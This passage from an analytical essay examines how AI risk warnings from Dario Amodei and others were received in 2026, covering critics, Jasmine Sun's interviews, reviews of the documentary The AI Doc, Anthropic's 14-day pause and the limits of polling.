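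David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, made a third accusation. He told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models scared them, but to stop pretending that their motives were "purely altruistic", because they would face huge legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. This casts doubt on the companies' motives but not on the danger, since a company that fears lawsuits over a cyberattack has good reason to be sincere when it warns about one.

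Amodei answers the charge of hypocrisy by arguing that staying out of AI development would not prevent the danger. In the September essay he writes that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He wants Anthropic to show that a careful company can succeed, so that others copy its safety practices, which he calls a "race to the top". This argument is consistent with believing in the danger. Coxon described the company's reasoning in much the same way before calling it a "hubristic gamble". The argument depends on two claims that outsiders can't easily check: that others would build equally dangerous systems without Anthropic, and that Anthropic does more to make its competitors safer than to speed them up.

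Amodei anticipated part of the credibility problem. In his 2024 essay on AI's benefits, he explained that he and his company had said little about those benefits partly because AI companies that praise AI can sound like propagandists. His essay on the dangers raises the opposite concern. It advises people to avoid "doomerism", by which he means treating AI risk in a quasi-religious way, and blames sensational voices in 2023 and 2024 for provoking a backlash. He has tried to avoid sounding like a propagandist or a prophet, but critics have accused him of both hype and doomerism.

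In 80,000 Hours' *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (2026), the journalist Jasmine Sun describes long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at the leading AI companies. When she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades, almost all of them had no idea. Most people she knows in the industry expect AI to displace many workers within a few years.

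She gives several reasons why they carry on. Many believe that cures and abundance would justify the harm along the way. Many also think somebody will build superintelligence whatever they do, and that they can best influence the result from the inside. Others want a financial stake in the future in case AI makes their skills worthless. A few influential people told her they cared little whether humans stay in charge, though she doesn't think this view is common.

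Sun's account makes it harder to dismiss the warnings as pure marketing, since people speaking off the record had little reason to market anything. But some of those she interviewed were friends or acquaintances, and nobody else can check what they said. She also thinks the suspicion of marketing has a real basis. She says the companies spent about five years stressing risk because it attracted talented staff and investors. Those statements are still on record, so reassurance now looks like "flip-flopping".

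Sun doubts that advertising can repair this. People ask her where the promised cancer cures are, and the companies lose credibility each time they repeat the promise without producing a cure. She thinks medical breakthroughs that people can see and use would help, as would a clear way of sharing the money. This resembles Ng's advice to make AI useful, but she thinks convenience would not be enough, because faster emails seem a poor trade for a chance of losing one's job or life.

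Suspicion can also distort coverage. When Sun writes about what AI can do, her editors almost always ask, "But isn't it just marketing?" She connects this with the grand promises journalists heard about cryptocurrency, which came to little. Her remedy is to ask academics, policymakers, both political parties and independent experts as well as the companies, and to take a risk more seriously when many of them agree. Journalists have not always consulted so widely. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a study of 30 years of American and British coverage in which ten AI scholars received 70% of the media space and journalists favoured industry experts over academics.

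The independent evaluators Amodei proposed could help for the same reason. Companies often warn about models the public has not seen, so listeners must take their word for it. An evaluator with inside access and no shares to sell could confirm or deny the warning. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the proposal "a great idea" and promised to do the same. To improve trust, however, the evaluators would need to be free to publish findings that embarrass the companies, including evidence that a company had exaggerated a danger.

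### A documentary about both beliefs

A documentary released in American cinemas in March 2026 was an attempt to bring the mixed belief to a mass audience. Its title, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, combines "apocalypse" and "optimist" to describe someone who sees both possibilities. The co-director Daniel Roher, who was about to become a father, asks leading experts what kind of world his child will live in. According to Common Sense Media, the first people he interviews expect superintelligent AI to make humans extinct. The film also explores AI's promise.

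Many critics recognised the mixture in *The AI Doc*. Rotten Tomatoes' summary of reviews calls the film a "balanced inquiry", and Common Sense Media found it "alarming but thoughtful". *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* on RogerEbert.com praised it for trying more to start a conversation than to draw conclusions. Even so, the review dwells on experts who fear that their children won't live to attend high school.

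Others thought the balance left the film with too little to say. Christy Lemire said it gave her "no actual answer but food for thought", and Ty Burr thought it did not go nearly far enough. Shave, in *The AI Doc*, called the film an "anxious shrug" that would grip newcomers but tell informed viewers little. Pulliam-Moore (2026), in *The AI Doc is an overwrought hype piece*, accused it of promoting the claims of both doomers and accelerationists, with too much access to its subjects and not enough thought. Viewers who doubt that AI is very powerful may think a film that presents both huge benefits and huge dangers is exaggerating both.

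A writer can express a mixed belief about AI and still recommend action, as Amodei does in his essay, which proposes three steps. The critics' complaints suggest that people who have heard both the benefits and the risks will want to know what follows from them, much as Wellcome's focus groups wanted to know who should act on antibiotic resistance.

The film took about $1.3 million at the box office, or roughly 100,000 to 130,000 visits at $10 to $13 a ticket. Coxon's posts had more than a thousand times as many views. But a film of an hour and three quarters could teach a person far more than a post, and others may have watched it at home. The reviews don't show what viewers learned, and nobody in them asked audiences how large they thought the benefits and risks were, or which they expected first.

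### Amodei's second essay

At the end of November, almost four weeks after the midterm elections, Amodei (2026) restated the mixed belief in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and made its conditions more prominent. He writes that AI can bring about "great good *and* great ill", and rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. For example, whether people can misuse a model depends on its safeguards, and whether they lose control of it depends partly on how carefully its developers train it. He therefore thinks the question is how to build AI as well as whether to build it.

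The essay proposes principles for legislation and announces a small first step. After training any model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving future AI. Amodei still opposes stopping altogether, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

This time, some of the sharpest criticism came from people who already feared AI. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi was frustrated that Amodei feels obliged to open with AI's great potential and the claim that all will be well if people do their jobs. He complained that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. The passage on benefits irritates readers who suspect Amodei of complacency, though it may reassure those who consider him a doomer.

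Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, objected that the slowdown Amodei proposed in September was too small. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the proposal to slowing down to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström (2026) decided in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have written 85, and he wants the car to stop. His criticism points to a risk in telling people that the outcome depends on human choices. They will compare the speaker's own choices with the danger he describes, and a two-week wait seems too small a response to the possible end of humanity.

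### Why polls and elections cannot isolate one message

The effect of these warnings is hard to isolate in opinion polls. Reuters and Ipsos found a small rise between August and September in the share of Americans who called AI's impact negative. Even if the rise was real, it would include the effect of everything else that happened between the two polls. In September alone, Americans could have heard about Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei, Trump's dismissal of the warnings and the continuing fight over data centres.

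Opposite effects could also cancel out. Suppose half of the public hears mainly about Coxon and the other half hears mainly Trump's reply. If the share who call AI harmful rises by six points in the first group and falls by six points in the second, the national figure would stay the same, and a pollster might conclude that neither message had any effect.

Comparing people who had heard of Coxon with people who had not would not solve the problem, because those who follow AI news closely may have been more worried to begin with. A survey that happened to be under way on 8 September could compare people interviewed just before his posts with people interviewed just after, which would rule out most other events as causes. But Hubinger and several politicians responded within about a day, so even this comparison would measure the effect of all of this news and not of Coxon's words alone.

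The November elections were an even less precise measure of what voters thought of the warnings, because candidates differed on many issues besides AI and politicians in both parties had expressed alarm about it.

Researchers could separate the effects of these messages by randomly assigning people to read Coxon's posts, the opening of Amodei's essay, Trump's reply or an unrelated text, then asking them about AI's benefits, risks and timing. The experiment would have worked best before the posts spread. Afterwards, many participants would already have seen the warning or a headline about it, so the results would mostly show the effect of hearing it again.
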